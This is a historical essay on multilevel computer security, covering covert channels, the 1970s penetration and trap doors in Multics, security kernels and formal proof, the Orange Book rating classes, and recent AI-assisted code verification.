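MITRE ran into more practical trouble when it applied the model to the PDP-11/45. A print spooler, the program that queues documents for the printers, has to read top-secret documents to print them. The *-property then forbids the spooler from putting an unclassified document in an unclassified printer's queue, because it might copy top-secret material into that document.

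Designers usually exempted the spooler from the *-property rather than build a separate printing path for every level, and they called such exempt programs trusted subjects. Programs that backed up files or connected the computer to a network needed similar exemptions. Each one became part of the trusted computing base, and somebody had to show that it would never mix information from different levels, even under attack. A working system would therefore need more code to be correct than the kernel's 1,000 instructions.

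Covert channels were harder to deal with. These are ways of passing information through a feature of the system that the model does not treat as holding information. Butler Lampson of Xerox introduced the term to the open literature in 1973, though defense specialists already knew of the problem.

Suppose a Trojan horse has access to top-secret data and works with an uncleared program. Both can read an unclassified file, but only the uncleared program can write to it. The system, like most multi-user systems, blocks writes to a file while another program is reading it. The Trojan horse opens the file for reading to signal a one and leaves it alone to signal a zero. The uncleared program keeps trying to write to the file and records a one when it is refused and a zero when it succeeds, so it receives the data without either program reading up or writing down.

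Programs can also signal through timing. If the Trojan horse keeps the processor busy until a particular moment, the accomplice program can read the clock when it next runs and treat the time as the message.

Covert channels are usually slow, and other users' activity interferes with them. At one bit a second, leaking a page of 2,000 characters would take about four hours, but leaking a 56-bit encryption key, which could be worth far more, would take less than a minute.

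Designers could close a channel by giving each user a separate copy of whatever the programs shared, but this often slowed the machine badly. A theoretical analysis in 1976 showed that no algorithm can certify the safety of every possible protection system, but left open whether people could analyse particular ones. The builders of one influential kernel decided that the best they could do was to reduce covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths". This made security against covert channels a matter of degree, whereas the panel had described computer security as a matter of completeness.

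### The Air Force stops paying

By the mid-1970s Schell was trying to put a kernel into a full-sized commercial system. Lipner recalls that some senior people in the Air Force thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, and that headquarters never fully backed the funding. The panel, by contrast, had seen "little hope" of a solution if the Air Force did nothing. But when Lipner reread the report about 40 years later, he was surprised that it hardly mentioned manufacturers who designed products for a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many. The panel had assumed that once the government finished the research and published its requirements, suppliers would build what it asked for.

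Schell also blamed a demand for evidence that was practically impossible to get. Officials wanted examples of enemy agents caught breaking into computers, but a competent agent would leave no trace.

The Air Force ordered an end to the programme in August 1976, and work had stopped by September 1977. According to Schell, the programme had completed $8 million worth of work, the same sum the panel had budgeted for the entire prototype, though the two figures may not cover the same tasks. The panel's schedule ran to 1978. Schell estimated that a full prototype still needed about $10 million and four years.

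## The attack on Multics and its repair, 1972–1985

Multics was the best available test of how secure a good initial design could make a system. MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began it in 1965 as the successor to CTSS, and the *Multics timeline 1965-2014* records its use until 2000. Honeywell, which took over General Electric's computer business in 1970, sold it commercially. The designers planned a "computer utility", a large machine serving customers with conflicting interests, so keeping those customers apart was a goal from the start. But a 1965 design paper, quoted in Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, ruled out protection against "sustained and intelligently conceived espionage".

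### What the design prevented

Multics kept programs and data in segments, blocks of memory that each had their own length and permissions. On every access, the processor checked a table for whether the current user could read, write or run the segment. The permissions came from a list, stored with each file, of who could do what.

The system also ran code in eight rings of decreasing privilege. The core of the operating system ran in ring 0, and users' programs normally ran in ring 4. A program in an outer ring could call ring 0 only through approved entry points. Software simulated the rings on the first Multics machine, the 645, while its successor, the Honeywell 6180, had them in hardware.

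These features and the choice of programming language nearly eliminated a flaw that later became one of the commonest on other systems. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside space for a short piece of input and then copies in a longer one without checking. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the program will go to next. An attacker can then direct the processor to instructions hidden in the input. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems. They credited several features:

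- Programmers wrote most of the system in PL/I, a language that requires a maximum length for every string of characters. The compiled program cuts off anything longer. In C, the language of Unix, a string simply runs until the first zero byte, so programmers have to check the length themselves.
- The processor refused to run anything in a segment marked as data.
- An address that ran off the end of one segment caused an error and could not reach into the next.
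- The stack, where programs keep their return addresses, grew in the direction that made an overflow run into unused space.

### An attack in 257 hours

The Air Force proposed strengthening Multics for its Pentagon data centre, whose users had different clearances. Honeywell declined because it considered the system secure enough already. Schell and Paul Karger, a young lieutenant who had also worked on Multics at MIT, set out to show that it wasn't. They did the work between March 1972 and June 1973 and published it as *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974).

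The project took less than half of one person's time. The team set out to find one flaw each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They practised on an Air Force machine in Rome, New York, then attacked MIT's system through ordinary accounts.

They ran a program for 1,100 hours to look for hardware component failures that would weaken security, and it found none. While experimenting with the program, however, they noticed that an unusual sequence of instructions made the processor skip its permission check. Honeywell told them informally that engineers had introduced the fault in a modification to MIT's machine and then made the same change everywhere else.

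They found three flaws in the software. In one, ring 0 checked that a user's request pointed to data the user could alter, then followed the pointer again to do the work. An attacker could make the pointer lead somewhere else the second time. The other two resembled the CTSS password leak, in which two reasonable decisions were unsafe together. Developers had moved a privileged routine out of ring 0 to make error handling faster, although its defenses were designed for friendly callers. They had also unlocked a register to help programming language designers, and never finished checking which parts of ring 0 relied on the lock.

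The team could use these flaws to impersonate any user, including an administrator, and to reset the dates that staff checked for signs of tampering. When one attempt crashed the system, the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

Karger and Schell estimated that the whole attack took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. Finding the hardware fault took 60 of those hours, but they found each software flaw in an hour or less. They thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of programming Multics could have done the same. Such an attacker would also have needed the source code, which any user of MIT's system could read, and preferably a second machine to practise on.

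The evaluators wanted to prove a point to Honeywell, but MIT's own records support their findings. In February 1974 Saltzer sent 19 colleagues *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which listed verified problems still unfixed at MIT.

The new 6180 hardware closed every hole the team had reported on the 645, but the team found others after a brief look at the new system. One arose because programmers, while converting the system, had merged tables that the old machine kept separate. This gave ordinary users a second route to routines meant for administrators. The team found and exploited this hole in less than five hours. In September 1973 they demonstrated it by sending an unauthorised message to the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974.

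### The trap door that Honeywell shipped

Schell expected a professional spy to plant a trap door, which would keep working after the maintenance staff repaired the accidental flaws. He and Karger tested whether a manufacturer would notice one.

Putting the first trap door in MIT's 645 system took the team 18 hours and $80 of computer time. The trap door did nothing unless a program supplied a 72-bit password, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. The team briefed Honeywell in the spring of 1973, and the company then removed this trap door before it could reach other sites.

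The team planted another trap door in the 6180 development system at MIT. Honeywell distributed it with the operating system, and the team confirmed that it had reached the Pentagon's machine. This version was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. The published evaluation contained a brief hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when auditors doing an intensive security audit at General Motors noticed that it returned an odd error code. Schell put the trap door's size at fewer than 10 instructions in 100,000, so a more carefully made one might have survived even that audit.

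A customer could try to remove such additions by recompiling the whole system from source code, which the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply for this purpose. But Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker could hide the trap door in the compiler. The compiler would then add the trap door to the operating system each time someone recompiled it, and would copy the code that did this into every new version of itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, he credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which was the Multics evaluation.

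### Labels for every customer

The 1974 evaluation concluded that Multics was not secure but was a much better starting point than its competitors. With improvements, it could serve users with secret and top-secret clearances together, assuming none of them would attack it. Opening it to users without clearances would require rebuilding it around a security kernel. The Air Force pursued both the improvements and the rebuilding.

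The improvements included the Access Isolation Mechanism, which gave every user and file a security level and enforced the Bell–LaPadula rules against reading up and writing down. According to Schell, the checks slowed Multics by less than 1 per cent. The Pentagon centre eventually installed six Multics machines, two of which held data at more than one security level. Everyone who used the classified machines had a clearance.

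The Air Force wanted an ordinary commercial product rather than a special government version, because it would be cheaper and would benefit from maintenance done for other customers. Honeywell therefore shipped the new controls to everyone, with all users and data set to the lowest level by default. Karger and Schell thought this mattered a great deal, because anyone writing applications for Multics had to make them work with mandatory controls. Other manufacturers sold such controls as an option that many application developers didn't know existed. However, Multics customers who never changed the default settings got no extra protection, because those settings treated all users alike.

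In a 1981 marketing article, Honeywell wrote that Multics was generally agreed to have the best data security of any large general-purpose computer. This may well have been true. The government's formal evaluation began in December 1982, and its penetration tests began in early 1984. Olin Sibert, a Multics specialist on the evaluation team, was "highly confident" that the team would find no serious flaws, but on the evening after the first day of discussion he wrote a successful attack.

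According to Sibert's account, which Van Vleck collected, the team then spent one to two person-years looking for flaws and found five that would let a user take over the system. All five were mistakes in implementation rather than design, and Honeywell could easily correct them. The team also found many more errors in which ring 0 checked something and then used it after it could have changed, though most were harmless. MIT researchers had searched for the same kind of error in 1973 and found at least eight that an attacker could exploit.

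Serious flaws had probably become harder to find since Karger and Schell's attack, though the comparison is rough because those two were not trying to find every flaw, and Sibert found his first in only an evening. After a decade of repairs and additions, Multics still had at least five ways for a user to seize control, despite its unusually good design, and its labels offered no protection against a user who did.

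Covert channels remained as well. One participant in the evaluation wrote a tool that passed data from top secret to unclassified at up to 110 bits a second, enough to leak a page of text in just over two minutes. A Honeywell developer responded with software that slowed the machine when it detected someone using a known channel.

The evaluators worried more about what was missing, including records of successful access to files, tests of the security features and adequate design documents. In July 1984, *A B2 Security Evaluation for Multics*, by Pozzo and Margulies, set out Honeywell's schedule for correcting the deficiencies. In 1985 Multics received a rating of B2, the third-highest of the Orange Book's seven grades, based partly on promises of further work. Honeywell never did that work because the product was cancelled in June 1986.

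### Why the rebuild stopped

In 1975, Schell started Project Guardian, the plan to rebuild Multics around a kernel. Honeywell, MIT and MITRE worked on it. The project included SCOMP, a secure minicomputer to handle Multics's communications.

Ring 0 then held about 44,000 lines of code, with another 10,000 in trusted programs outside it. Some of the code in ring 0 was there only to make the system faster. For example, the dynamic linker, which connects a running program to the routines it calls, did not need special privileges. MIT researchers built prototypes that moved such functions out. The prototypes suggested that the kernel could shrink by half, but the system would be noticeably slower, and recovering the speed would take considerable further work. Half of ring 0 would still have been more than 20,000 lines, while MITRE's laboratory kernel had about 1,000 instructions. It is therefore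 uncertain whether Guardian could have produced a kernel small enough to analyse completely, even with full funding.

In *Multilevel Computer Security Requirements of the World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1978), Fred Shafer of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reconstructs the decision to stop. The Pentagon's research director told the Air Force on 4 August 1976 to defer $1.3 million of research spending. On 23 August the Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the whole multilevel security programme for lack of money. The programme had spent more than $9.1 million, somewhat above Schell's figure for completed work. As recently as June, another Pentagon office had told the auditors that support would continue through fiscal year 1981.

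The official explanation was therefore a shortage of funds. Schell objected that the Air Force also ended parts of the programme that had money. Like Lipner, he blamed officials' faith in industry. He also thought nobody had a strong reason to defend the work, because the offices that approved a computer's security were not liable if it failed.

Shafer blamed the lack of a central authority over computer security. The Army and Navy were waiting for the Air Force's results, while one part of the Pentagon supported the programme and another cut its budget. Later events fit this explanation well. In February 1977 the acting head of the office that had ordered the deferral recommended a strong programme in computer security, but by then the Air Force had broken up most of its team. The plan the Air Force drew up that spring did not directly address large general-purpose computers, and Shafer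 thought ARPA might need several years to regain the lost expertise.

The deferred $1.3 million was far less than the $100 million a year that the Anderson panel thought the Air Force was losing. But that loss was spread across many commands, so the office that paid for a kernel would have seen little of the saving in its own budget. This may be why the programme was easy to cut despite its favourable estimate of costs and benefits.

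### Worse, not better

In 2002 Karger and Schell concluded that security had "gotten worse, not better" since their evaluation. Most products then on sale lacked many of the protections Multics had in the early 1970s, let alone a kernel. For example, many operating systems had only recently begun to stop the processor from running data as instructions. Systems had also grown. All of ring 0 took up about 628 kilobytes in 1973, while the NSA's module for adding mandatory controls to Linux was about 1,767 kilobytes with its example policy, not counting Linux itself. Karger and Schell warned that these figures were inexact.

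Both men had gone on to work on security kernels, so they were not neutral about the remedy. They also compared protections without measuring how often attackers succeeded. But the missing protections were documented, and the comparison probably made the newer systems look safer than they were. Multics ran in a locked room under trained operators, while the owner of a desktop computer connected to the internet usually had no training.

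They thought this was because the builders of minicomputers and personal computers had wrongly assumed that these machines needed less security. By the time networks exposed the machines to strangers, the operating systems and applications were already in wide use. Manufacturers told Karger and Schell's generation of researchers that customers would not pay for high assurance, while customers said that nobody had offered them a mainstream product with it.

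Multics security improved fairly steadily, from simulated rings to hardware rings, then to mandatory labels and an outside evaluation. Most of that progress did not pass to the cheaper machines that replaced Multics. Anyone who forecasts from the improvement of one system is therefore assuming that people will keep using that kind of system, or that the builders of the next kind will adopt its protections.

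## Security kernels and the cost of proof, 1973–1991

Project Guardian stopped before anyone could find out whether a full-sized kernel could be small enough to analyse completely. Other teams kept working on that question through the 1970s and 1980s, and most hoped to answer it with mathematical proof. The Anderson panel had suggested using proof in 1972, although Schaefer recalls that the panel thought proving a whole operating system correct was well beyond what people could do unaided.

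### What a proof proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program has a stated property in every possible case, whereas testing checks only some cases.

Proving a kernel secure involves three descriptions of it: a security model, usually Bell–LaPadula, that defines which states are secure; a specification of exactly what each kernel routine does; and the code itself. A design proof shows that the specification satisfies the model, and a code proof shows that the code correctly implements the specification.

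The specification of a routine that opens files for reading might let it grant a request only if the user's level dominates the file's, the table of permissions allows the access, and the level of every file the program is already writing to dominates the new file's. Otherwise the routine must refuse and change nothing. The design proof assumes that the system is secure when the request arrives. If the routine refuses, nothing changes, so the system is still secure. If it grants the request, the only change is one new read access, and the three checks are exactly the conditions the model requires that access to meet. The provers then repeat the argument for every other routine.

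The code proof is much longer, because it has to cover each instruction. Suppose a security level can include 16 compartments, but the loop that compares levels checks only the first 15. The design proof still holds, because the specification is correct, but a user who lacks the sixteenth compartment can read files in it. A code proof would fail at that loop, because the loop doesn't check every compartment. Both proofs assume that the hardware works, so neither would have caught the Multics processor that sometimes skipped its permission check.

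The Orange Book's highest grade, A1, ended up requiring only a design proof. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who created one of the main theorem-proving programs, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" in 1985. They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and another wrote the specification. Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute in California, defended design proofs. He argued that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its manufacturer would be three or four releases ahead. He also thought code proofs were "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong", so it made sense to look for errors in the design first.

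Neumann was probably right about where to start, but the Multics evaluation supports Boyer and Moore. All five serious flaws that the evaluators found in Multics were implementation mistakes, which a design proof would have missed.

### Seven attempts

MacKenzie and Pottinger and Lipner describe seven projects that tried to combine secure design with some form of proof.

| Project | Builder | Dates | Size or effort | Outcome |
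|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSOS | SRI International | 1973–1980 | 400-page specification | proofs incomplete |
| UCLA Data Secure Unix | University of California, Los Angeles | late 1970s | 35–40 per cent of the kernel verified | never finished |
| KSOS | Ford Aerospace | late 1970s to early 1980s | no figure | no high-grade evaluation by 1990 |
| AUTODIN II | Western Union, with Ford Aerospace and SDC | 1976–1982 | two and a half years late | certified, then cancelled |
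| SCOMP | Honeywell | about 1975–1985 | 10,000-line kernel, plus 10,000 lines of other trusted software | A1 rating, under 30 sales |
| Blacker | SDC | 1984–1991 | five years of evaluation | A1 rating |
| VAX security kernel | Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) | 1981–1990 | almost 50,000 statements | cancelled before sale |

PSOS, the Provably Secure Operating System, was the most ambitious of these projects. The NSA paid for it, and the SRI team specified an entire operating system rather than just a kernel because they thought a kernel would tie users to one security model. They did much of the work of proving that the specification obeyed the model, but only some of the work needed to prove the implementation. In their 1980 report, they suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system".

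The UCLA team put more effort into verifying the lowest-level code of a kernel for running Unix on a PDP-11 than into specifications. After verifying 35 to 40 per cent of the kernel, the team thought it could finish with enough resources. ARPA funded both this work and KSOS, which was meant to put a multilevel kernel underneath Unix in a form that agencies could use. In 1982 the Pentagon's evaluators still listed KSOS as a candidate for the highest grade.

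AUTODIN II was supposed to be a working network for the whole Department of Defense, carrying data of several classifications. In late 1976 the department chose a design based on a kernel and formal verification over a rival plan to add encryption to a network like the ARPANET, ARPA's experimental computer network. The request for proposals had not adequately defined "kernel" or the proofs it required, and the parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification". The system eventually received its security certification, but it was late, and officials worried about its cost and whether it would survive an attack, so in 1982 the department returned to the encryption plan.

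SDC learned from AUTODIN II that proof and programming could be hard to coordinate. Its programmers treated the formal specifications as another kind of code and couldn't understand them, let alone prove anything about them. SDC then gave the work to mathematicians, but the programmers finished first and departed from the written design. The mathematicians ended up deriving the formal specification from the code. Proving that such a specification is secure may reveal something about the program, but it comes too late to guide the design.

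For Blacker, a set of devices to secure the Pentagon's data network, SDC taught the programmers the formal notation and trained the mathematicians in the programming tools. The mathematicians also had to check all the design documents and later the code, which helped them find problems early. They still wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before it had the right level of detail. The proof left out Blacker's encryption functions because SDC judged that treating them formally was beyond the state of the art.

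The kernels were also much larger than the panel had imagined. SCOMP's was about ten times the size of MITRE's laboratory kernel, and the VAX kernel was almost 50 times as large as MITRE's. Schaefer thinks the panel had confused smallness with simplicity. Some companies limited the length of each module, so their programmers stopped at the limit and continued in another module, which made the program harder to follow. Strict separation between modules also slowed the machine, and the workarounds made the code larger and more complicated. The Orange Book therefore called for a mechanism of "sufficiently simple organization" rather than the small one the panel had asked for.

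### How long would a code proof have taken?

One early project did finish a code proof, using the University of Texas's Gypsy system to verify the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. A contemporary estimate based on that project was that a highly trained specialist could verify perhaps 2 to 6 lines per working day. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists at the time.

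This rate gives a rough estimate of the effort that code proofs would have taken for the larger kernels. The effort in person-years is the number of lines divided by the lines verified per day, then divided by an assumed 220 working days a year.

| Software | Size | At 6 lines a day | At 2 lines a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's laboratory kernel | 1,000 | 0.8 person-years | 2.3 person-years |
| SCOMP's kernel | 10,000 | 8 | 23 |
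| SCOMP's kernel and other trusted software | 20,000 | 15 | 45 |
| VAX security kernel | 50,000 | 38 | 114 |

The estimate counts an instruction or a statement as one line, and it leaves out the design proof and the writing of the software. It assumes that the rate stays the same for larger programs and that nobody changes the code during the proof. The results are probably too low for the VAX kernel, because parts of a large program can interact in more ways, and every change to the code would mean repeating some of the work. Better tools might have raised the rate, though.

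The estimate for SCOMP's kernel is five specialists working for one and a half to four and a half years. A determined government could have paid for that. The VAX kernel would have needed 20 specialists, at least a tenth of the field, for two to six years, and DEC would have had to leave the kernel unchanged throughout. Manufacturers were right to regard this as impractical for a commercial product.

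Design proofs were difficult to produce. An account of SCOMP's verification describes the tools as slow, hard to use and unable to handle a complex specification completely, so people had to do much tedious analysis by hand. The government's rules added to the difficulty. Once its evaluators endorsed a verification tool, the developers had to convert it to run on Multics, just as most users were moving to stand-alone machines. Endorsed tools also came under export controls. Stephen Walker, who had funded much of the research at ARPA and the Pentagon, complained that these rules used up everyone's energy without advancing the technology, then restricted who could see or use the results.

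### Why the finished systems sold poorly

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it moved the system to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3, the next grade down. Honeywell stopped the formal work and aimed for B3. An updated SCOMP was still on sale in 2014, under another name and owner. According to Lipner, it was the only high-assurance system of its generation to survive.

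Government agencies had helped make the market for secure systems look larger than it was by asking for strong security when they invited bids, then weakening or waiving the requirement. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which demonstrably secure systems took years to build and evaluate, so they were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Agencies then bought cheaper, newer and less secure products, and low sales pushed the price of the secure systems up further.

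Few customers outside the military wanted these products, which limited the market. Banks worried more about unauthorised changes to their records than about disclosure, and they had no system of clearances for a kernel to enforce. Most companies did not think they faced an enemy that justified paying for proof.

The VAX security kernel had the best chance of breaking the circle, because DEC was a major manufacturer and the kernel ran on its main line of computers. DEC conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype running in 1984. The developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network. Full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

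Lipner, who managed the group responsible, cancelled it in 1990 because he did not think enough customers would buy it. He gave several reasons:

- The hardware it ran on was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive compared with DEC's newest machines.
- The developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, to save time. Potential customers objected.
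- The kernel was for time-sharing, and much of the world had moved to workstations, which give each user a separate computer.
- US export controls on systems graded B3 or A1 would probably have interfered with many sales, even to close NATO allies.

DEC had plans to deal with the technical problems, but Lipner doubted that sales would ever cover the cost. Some people who had worked on the kernel disagreed and thought there were enough potential users.

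SCOMP's sales favour Lipner's view, as does IBM's decision in the same period to stop marketing a secure version of Xenix, its Unix-like system for personal computers, and give it away. But both sides were guessing about a product that DEC never put on sale. SCOMP's sales are also weak evidence about demand for a secure system that was up to date, worked on office networks and could be exported freely, because nobody offered one.

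Lipner's reasons for the cancellation have more to do with the eight years between conception and field testing, during which both the hardware and the customers changed, than with proof. DEC never tried to prove the code, which an A1 rating did not require, so the labour of doing so cannot explain the cancellation. DEC had not even finished the formal specification.

### seL4 and the return of code proof

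The first widely known proof of a complete general-purpose kernel's code came in 2009, for a small kernel called seL4. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. With 220 working days in a year, that comes to about two lines of C per person per day, the bottom of the range estimated for specialists in the 1980s. The comparison is rough because the two proofs may not have established equally strong properties, but it gives no sign that proving code by hand had become much faster in a quarter of a century.

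Neumann's objection about moving targets also still applied. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, has had to extend them to AArch64, the 64-bit version of the Arm processor design. For AArch64, it proved in 2024 that the kernel's code matches its specification, in 2025 that programs cannot make unauthorised changes, and in August 2026 that programs cannot learn information without authorisation. These proofs depend on a published list of assumptions.

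Language models have changed the amount of labour that proof requires more than anything in the previous 40 years. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that they suit this work because a proof checker, a small program that people can verify separately, examines every step and rejects invalid proofs. Even when a model produces a lot of nonsense, none of it is accepted, and the model can try again.

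Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal verification company. Their system used the model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are collections of routines that other programs use, for example to read a particular kind of file.

The starting point was a set of fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned "this test does not crash" into a mathematical statement about every input up to a limit. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope:

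- The proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which calls certain functions in one of the libraries.
- For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).
- Each program runs as a single thread, with all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory.
- The processor is a mathematical model of RISC-V, an open processor design, and the behaviour of Linux is also modelled.

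The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with roughly 600,000 lines for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some of the proofs therefore apply to the repaired code, so users who still have the old versions of those libraries don't get the guarantee.

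These properties are narrower than seL4's. They rule out buffer overflows in the code the tests reach, but they don't cover functions the tests never call, or multithreaded programs. They also don't establish that a library gives the right answer. The Tymshare compiler could have been proved to have these properties even though it overwrote the billing file, because it neither crashed nor touched memory it shouldn't have.

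AI agents have also proved stronger properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied a Google DeepMind system to the library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. The system's agents proved, among other things, that the code authenticates the people in a conversation and that stealing current keys does not expose earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and apply to the unmodified machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a whole Linux program on x86 processors, which are far more widely used than RISC-V ones.

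All three projects go further than the Orange Book ever required. They prove properties of the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If someone had hidden a trap door in the compiler, as Karger and Schell had warned could happen, the compiler's output would be part of the code under examination. A proof that the program does exactly what its specification requires, and nothing else, would expose the trap door, but a proof that the program never crashes could miss it, because a trap door doesn't need to cause a crash.

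Faster proof could also have removed one of the VAX kernel's problems. If a team can redo its proofs in weeks, it can keep up with new hardware and releases, which makes Neumann's objection much weaker. The kernel would still have faced export controls and a lack of buyers.

People still have to decide what to prove. The Signal proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proof checker takes as given, which is more than all the trusted software in SCOMP. A mistake in those lines could make a valid proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications, models and assumptions become the bottleneck. Both work for a company that sells verification, but the three projects support their argument.

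Tolmach and Klaus take their example from agent software. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. They call this excellent bug-finding, but point out that it does not prove the code is correct.

A developer could specify that an email assistant's runtime never sends a message outside the company without the user's approval, and then prove that it doesn't. It is much harder to specify that the assistant sends only what its user would want, because a proof needs an exact definition and there isn't one for what a user would want.

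## The Orange Book and graded evaluation, 1979–2014

After the Air Force ended Project Guardian in 1976, Stephen Walker kept ARPA funding several kernel projects. In 1978 he moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon had been paying contractors to build secure systems. Under Walker's new approach, it would publish a scale for rating security, encourage manufacturers to improve their ordinary products, and grade the results.

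### From building systems to grading them

The Pentagon's special-purpose systems were getting harder to maintain. Manufacturers stopped making the hardware, the developers moved to other projects and, as Schaefer recalls, knowledge of how the systems worked gradually disappeared. Commercial products that manufacturers maintained for all their customers would avoid this. Manufacturers also disliked this plan less than building security kernels to government specifications. Lipner could not establish exactly when or why Walker changed course. Sheila Brand, later the main author of the Orange Book, traced the change to a 1977 workshop on auditing computers.

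Grading fitted Walker's view of security. "Protection is always provided in relative quantities," Walker wrote in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* in 1980. The Anderson panel had wanted a mechanism that people could analyse completely. Walker thought the research on kernels had achieved less than this but was still useful, because it let the owner of a system see which weaknesses remained and judge whether the likely attackers could use them.

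Walker expected trouble over who would do the grading. The NSA already protected the government's communications by giving a company a contract, clearing its staff and telling it exactly what to make. He doubted this would work with manufacturers who sold to everybody. Early in 1980 he began circulating a proposal to put an evaluation centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency that advised the rest of the government on buying computers.

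According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Walker explained this to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, that August. Inman listened quietly until Walker mentioned the Bureau, then pounded his desk, shouted, "I will never let that happen," and threatened to go to the President. He then became friendlier and offered to support a centre inside the NSA, a compromise he had already worked out with Walker's boss without Walker's knowledge. Walker accepted on condition that the centre would not treat manufacturers as the NSA's communications staff did.

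The centre opened in 1981, with Schell as deputy director. It published its criteria and discussed them openly, which was a considerable change for the NSA. The NSA merged its computer and communications security branches in 1985 and absorbed the centre's research and evaluation work in 1990.

### Seven classes

MITRE had already drafted a scale at Walker's request. *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979) set out seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, based on the policy a system enforces, the mechanisms that enforce it, and the assurance that those mechanisms work. Every level from 2 up required mandatory access control. The top three levels differed mainly in what someone had to prove or analyse: the design at level 4, the source code at level 5, and the compiled machine code at level 6.

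The scale dealt mostly with keeping data secret and much less with stopping people from altering it. Nibaldi suspected this emphasis came from people used to paper, who assumed that "all classified information is available elsewhere in triplicate".

When the new centre started turning her levels into official criteria, Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed instead that developers choose the policies, mechanisms and assurance measures that suited the intended use. For example, a system that handled only fixed transactions might not need every protection that a system open to programmers did. Schell objected on behalf of the Pentagon's procurement officers, and his view prevailed. He argued that the officers were experts in specifying purchases and could not be expected to compare combinations of technical measures, so they needed a short list in strict order from which they could ask for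 a given class or better.

Dan Edwards, who had coined "Trojan horse", modelled the class names on bond ratings. Letters marked the main divisions, from D up to A, and within a division a higher number meant more security. Because each division started at 1, nobody could later add an easier class at the bottom of it.

The first public draft came out in May 1982, in a powder-blue cover. It gave real or planned systems as examples of most of the classes, and it included an eighth class, A2, which required a proof of the code as well as the design. The authors hoped to publish the final version that October, but comments from industry and government filled file drawers. The text grew from 43 pages to 117, partly because buyers wanted each class's requirements in one place so they could copy them into a contract. The authors removed A2 because nobody could yet meet it, and they also removed the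 examples. The centre published the book in its orange cover on 15 August 1983.

The table condenses the official summary of the classes, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991). Each class from C2 up includes the requirements of the one below it. A year on its own is the year the product received that rating. The two systems marked "1982 draft" are only examples the first draft named for those classes.

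| Class | What it required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D, minimal protection | nothing; for systems that failed to reach a higher class | KVM, by Schaefer's reckoning |
| C1, discretionary security protection | users can keep others from reading or destroying their files | RACF (1984) |
| C2, controlled access protection | finer control, and a record of what each person does | ACF2 (1984) |
| B1, labeled security protection | labels and mandatory access control for a defined set of users and files | GCOS with added controls (1982 draft) |
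| B2, structured protection | mandatory control over everything, a formal policy model, and attention to covert channels | Multics (1985) |
| B3, security domains | a trusted computing base that meets the three requirements for a reference monitor | Project Guardian's unfinished Multics (1982 draft) |
| A1, verified design | the same features as B3, with a formal specification and a proof of the design | SCOMP (1985) |

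Most products on the market in 1982 had no mandatory controls. The centre included C1 and C2 so that their manufacturers could get a rating straight away, and expected them to move to higher ratings as demand grew. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". In the first draft, a B1 system needed labels but did not have to stop a program from copying secret data into an unclassified file. The final version restored that rule so that application developers would face the same restrictions on every system from B1 up.

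The Orange Book did not become binding on the whole Department of Defense until 26 December 1985. One agency wanted an extra class, C3, to suit its own policies. More than one agency wanted the criteria to be optional, because nobody had demonstrated a threat that justified the expense. The centre had by then learned from its first evaluations that some requirements were faulty. Its managers would not revise the text while they were seeking everyone's agreement to it, so Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist, had to defend criteria he knew were flawed.

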